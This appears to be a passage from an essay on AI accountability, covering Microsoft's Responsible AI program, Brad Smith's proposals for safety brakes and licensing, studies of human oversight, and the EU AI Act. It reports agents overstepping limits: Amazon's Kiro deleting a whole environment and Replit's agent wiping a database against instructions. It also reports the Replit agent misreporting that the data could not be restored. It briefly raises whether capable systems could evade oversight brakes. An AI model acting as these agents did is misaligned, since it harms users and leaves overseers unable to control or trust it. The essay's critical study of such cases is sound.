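The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known version of this objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which also relies on a few broad principles. Medicine has a shared duty to the patient, long professional traditions, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional penalties for violating them. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks all of these. He also thought that broad words such as "fairness" can hide deep disagreements, because people with opposite views can all endorse them.

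The Responsible AI Standard is a good reply about practice. A team that has to measure how often its system fails has much less room for evasion than one that has only promised to be safe. Reviewing individual cases also helps, since precedent can make a vague word more definite over time, as it does in the courts.

The rest of the objection still holds. A court's precedents constrain it partly because lawyers can read them and complain when a judge departs from them. Most of Microsoft's precedents are unpublished, so customers and the public cannot argue that the company has treated two similar cases differently. Its engineers also have no duty like a doctor's duty to the patient. The principles do not settle whose interests come first when a product is profitable but bad for the people it monitors.

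### Can employees police their employer?

Microsoft employs the people who review its products. Crampton wrote in 2023 that she reported to Smith, who also co-led the Responsible AI Council, the executive group that oversees the program. A reviewer who wants to block an important product may have to persuade people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

Microsoft can fairly reply that insiders can examine a product months before its release, talk to its engineers and demand changes while they are still easy to make. An outside board that met a few times a year would probably catch less. Smith also has reason to be cautious, because a public failure would damage the company and its standing with governments.

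The Bing chatbot is a difficult case for that reply. Microsoft reported that the chatbot had gone through the full review process, involving both the Office of Responsible AI and Aether, and that attack testing of GPT-4 had been under way since late summer 2022. The chatbot still misbehaved within days of the preview. The review may well have prevented worse behavior, but the failure shows that approval by a large internal program is weak evidence that a product will behave well, especially when a company is eager to release it.

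In March 2023, a month after the Bing preview, news of layoffs on Microsoft's Ethics and Society team raised further doubts. The team was separate from the Office of Responsible AI. Crampton said that in 2022 Microsoft had moved some of the team's members into user research and design teams and invested in the group responsible for its OpenAI services. It then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. She said experience had shown that spreading expertise through the company was more effective than having a single team.

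Seven people out of nearly 350 is a small cut, and critics were wrong to conclude that Microsoft had abandoned AI ethics. Crampton's argument for spreading expertise also has merit, because a specialist who works alongside the designers can influence a product from the start. But that specialist usually answers to managers who want to release the product, while a separate team is freer to say that the whole idea is a mistake. Microsoft closed such a team just as it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products, when such dissent would have been most valuable.

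### What outsiders can check in late 2026

Microsoft published its latest transparency report on September 1, 2026. Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, still lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly and includes senior executives from every part of the business. A committee of Microsoft's board oversees the program, and employees known as champions help product groups apply the rules. In 2025 the Office added a program to examine new abilities, such as memory and controlling a computer, before formal rules exist for them. Microsoft named the Aether committee in its 2025 report but not in the main text of the 2026 report. The omission does not prove that the committee has closed or lost influence.

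Outsiders can read the 2022 version of the Standard and the documents in which Microsoft describes the purposes and limits of its products. Microsoft had published 33 of these documents by May 2024, according to its first transparency report, and it added 20 in a newer format in the first part of 2026. Independent auditors have certified the management systems behind products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot under ISO 42001, an international standard. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows its process, but not that the resulting decisions are good.

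Researchers can also test the products. Microsoft's security center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Outside researchers found, for example, that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the fault. In September 2026, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* also invited public comment on a code of conduct for the company's own AI models.

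Microsoft's decisions about individual sales are mostly not public. Its 2026 report doesn't count refusals, so outsiders cannot work out whether reviewers turn down one case in ten or one in a thousand. A low number would not necessarily be bad, since teams may drop hopeless ideas before reporting them, but the public would learn more from a yearly total of refusals, with a short reason for each, than from the number of reviews. Microsoft could publish this without naming its customers. In *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, Smith and Crampton wrote that the reports help the company to "hold ourselves accountable". Smith's principle of accountability to everyone else is more demanding, and the public cannot see how often executives accept a reviewer's refusal.

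## Who answers for a decision that a machine makes?

Microsoft's reviewers do most of their work before a customer starts using a product. After that, the software's decisions affect people who have never dealt with Microsoft, and some of those decisions will be wrong. Smith and Browne insist that machines must be accountable to people, and that the people who design them must be accountable to everyone else.

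Suppose a bank's software scores a woman's loan application and recommends refusing it. For the software to be accountable to people, a loan officer must be able to see which facts lowered the score, have time to check them, and have the authority to approve the loan anyway. The bank must also be able to switch the software off if it makes the same mistake with thousands of applicants.

The designers answer to everyone else only if the woman can learn why the bank refused her and take a complaint to somebody the bank doesn't control, such as a regulator or a court. That body will need records from both the bank and its software supplier, because the supplier may have trained the model on skewed data, or the bank may have set the passing score too high.

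Refused applicants who dealt with a human adviser have long been able to ask for the adviser's reasons and, if the reasons are poor, complain to a supervisor or a regulator. Blog of the APA (2023), a publication of the American Philosophical Association, argued that accountability is much easier to avoid when a machine makes the decision. In principle, the law does not allow this, and Microsoft wrote in *Governing AI* that nobody is proposing a new legal defense of blaming the machine. A US bank may not discriminate by race or sex in its lending, whether or not it uses AI, and it must give refused applicants specific reasons.

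### An oath for developers

In *The Future Computed*, Smith and Shum suggested considering a Hippocratic oath, an early idea for making designers answerable. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Smith raised it again in his Princeton lecture in March 2018, when he asked how society could hold AI innovators accountable. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, soon drafted an oath by adapting the medical one.

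An oath might help an engineer refuse a bad project, because she could point to something besides her own opinion. But medical boards, which can take away a doctor's license, do more to discipline doctors than an oath does. Software engineers don't need a license, and if one refuses a project, a manager can give it to someone else. An oath also fits poorly with the way companies build software. In lending, for example, one team collects the data, another trains the model, a third sells it, and the bank chooses the passing score. All of them could keep their oath in good faith, and the bank could still unfairly refuse someone a loan.

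Smith and Browne conclude their book by giving the decisive role to elected officials, who alone can make laws. Companies, in their view, can help by testing new ideas and moving faster, especially across borders. Smith and Browne add that governments need to regulate themselves as well as technology, which matters when a government is the customer.

### Brakes and licenses

Smith turned the demand into detailed policy proposals in 2023. *Governing AI*, which Microsoft published that May, starts from the rule of law and would leave most uses of AI, including lending, to existing laws. It proposes new laws for AI that controls critical infrastructure and for the most powerful models.

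The infrastructure proposal is for "safety brakes", which Smith compares to the device Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting the cable of his own elevator. Governments would first define which systems need a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with systems, such as one running a power grid, that act at least partly on their own, affect large networks and the physical world, and could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to build in a way to detect unintended behavior and disengage the system. Operators would have to test the system regularly and run it only in a licensed data center with a second, separate way to stop it.

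Microsoft also endorsed a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to require licenses for developing the most capable models, and wanted a new agency to issue them. A developer would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterward. Data centers would need licenses too. For sensitive uses, their operators would have to know who their customers were, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules.

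Smith took these ideas to the US Senate that September. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he supported a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would put licensing under an independent body. He also said Congress should replace Section 230, which shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, with approaches better suited to AI. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), he proposed including brakes and licenses in a voluntary code among the G7 countries. His model was civil aviation, where common standards allow an airplane to fly between Brussels and New York without being refitted.

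Licensing would also benefit Microsoft, which can afford the paperwork and rents out the data centers. That is a reason to look closely at the details, though it doesn't make the idea wrong. A more serious problem is that a capable system might get around its brake. Microsoft raised this objection itself and answered that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight. That was a fair answer in 2023, but it depended on the limits of those models, and today's are far more capable.

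### Has Smith's position moved?

In January 2025, Smith published an essay, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, which warned against slowing American companies with heavy-handed regulation. When he testified to the Senate again that May, his main requests were for faster permits, more training for workers and wider exports. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress had not passed the federal licensing law that Smith had wanted, so a ban on state laws would have left AI companies answerable to fewer people. Senators voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. Microsoft was more accommodating in Europe, where it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign.

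By 2026 Smith was again asking for rules. Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, reports that in July he complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, after abrupt export-control moves on Anthropic and OpenAI. In October he told the BBC, "Your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI." Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reported that he wanted global rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, lists three demands: mandatory reports when AI causes harm, emergency brakes for rogue systems, and independent, government-led evaluation of products before release.

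The three demands still include the brake from 2023, which now seems to cover more than critical infrastructure, but they don't include the license. Evaluation before release could amount to much the same thing as a license if a government can block a product that fails, but if the company may sell it anyway, the evaluation is only advisory. Smith has consistently supported human control, but the amount of binding law he asks for has changed. He asked for the least in 2025, when the administration in Washington was most hostile to regulation.

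### Can people correct the machine?

Human oversight depends on a person noticing a machine's error and acting on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect.

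People sometimes trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. London police testing live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. People also override good advice. Judges in several US jurisdictions often rejected a program's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and many judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

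*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on lending and hiring that is closer to the case of the refused loan. The experiment recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. In the lending half, earlier participants had received a small sum that tripled in value and had decided how much of it to pay back. The professionals then chose one borrower from each pair and earned money according to what their chosen borrowers had returned. Some worked without software, some had a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" one that used both and favored men and Germans.

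Without software, the professionals slightly favored women. With the fair program that preference disappeared, and with the generic program they discriminated against women. They followed the two programs equally often, although the researchers had told users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals chose the candidate the program graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the difference in grades was large. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as distrust of algorithms rather than automation bias.

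The stakes were only a few euros, and a real bank would have more information and rules. Still, the result counts against the idea that a human check removes bias. The overseers were skeptical, but not of the program that deserved it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

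Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in a decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This is slower than adding a person to approve each result, but it requires someone to answer the question in Smith and Browne's chapter title, what computers should do, before anyone is refused.

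### The moral crumple zone

A weak human check can also do harm by giving everyone else somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that normally corrected their mistakes. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the stall warning stopped because the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer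 rejected the reading, and the warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the error. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal error, but she argues that other people had more control over the conditions that made it likely. The same is true of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognize the woman correctly, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided years earlier not to charge Uber.

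The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents, and that the technicians had no way to see the fault. A loan officer who has three minutes for each file is in a worse position, because she cannot investigate the score but her signature will be on the refusal.

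### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps between human instructions, so nobody can approve each one. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe how, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had to fix a defect in an online service. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the whole environment, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had never extended the rule to agents. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad.

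Medsker and Virmani see the engineer as a moral crumple zone. Amazon's explanation is partly right, since the agent could delete only what somebody had allowed it to. But Amazon decides how permissions and approval rules work, and it had designed them for people.

Agents can also mislead the person overseeing them. In 2025 an agent from the company Replit wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction not to touch it. It then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

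Medsker and Virmani say that for oversight to be real, a person must be told what the agent proposes and whether anyone can undo it, have enough time to evaluate the proposal, and be able to refuse it in a way the system enforces. For long tasks, much of this work happens before and after the agent runs. Someone has to limit in advance what the agent can reach, and the system has to record what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be false. Asking for approval at every step is no substitute, because a person who sees 50 requests an hour will soon approve them without reading them.

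### Is software easier to correct than people?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan thinks bias is easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a person. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he compared two of his own studies. In the first, he and a colleague spent months sending employers fictitious résumés and found that a white-sounding name brought 50% more callbacks. They still could not say which firms were at fault or change the minds of the people doing the hiring. In the second, he and his colleagues examined software that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care. It measured sickness by past spending, which understated the needs of Black patients because society spends less on them. The researchers found the bias by analyzing data and soon built a prototype that would correct it.

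Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that punishing people is only a means to better behavior, and often a clumsy one, whereas a company can monitor its software constantly and rewrite it as soon as a problem appears.

This is a strong argument against assuming that human decisions are safer. A bank can test its software by rerunning 10,000 old applications with only the applicant's sex changed, but it can't test a loan officer that way. For the test to lead to a correction, someone must have the data, a reason to look, and the power to insist on a fix. Mullainathan says the benefits depend on "proper regulation", including stored records and trained auditors. Correcting the software also doesn't help women it has already refused unless the bank reopens their cases.

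### The Israeli military unit

Microsoft had to answer for a customer's conduct in 2025. In May it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 6 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

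Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help with a new review. On September 25 Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He said the reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's business records, because the company had promised customers not to read their data. He also said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, but the ministry kept other services, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

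Microsoft did more than most suppliers would have, and it acted against an important customer. But its earlier review had missed the use, which journalists and their sources then exposed. Employees had protested for more than a year, and Microsoft fired several of them, including some who joined a sit-in in Smith's office. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had no way to question Microsoft.

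In 2023, Smith proposed that cloud companies should know their customers in sensitive cases. Microsoft knew who this customer was, but not what it stored. A cloud company that inspected everyone's files would itself be dangerous, so the better remedy is probably to ask harder questions before signing such a contract and let outsiders audit the answers.

### What binding law adds

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including most that assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a bank officer in that role would need the power to approve a loan the system had rejected.

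The Act also requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how a court might apply this requirement. To show that a loan officer deferred too much to the software, a court needs some idea of what an unbiased decision would have been, but people disagree about what is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony may be the only workable proof for now.

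These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove their case.

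A refused applicant in Europe still has some protection in the meantime. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling closes part of the loophole Green identified, in which a company adds a token human to escape the rule. The AI Act does not cover a case like Unit 8200's, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.
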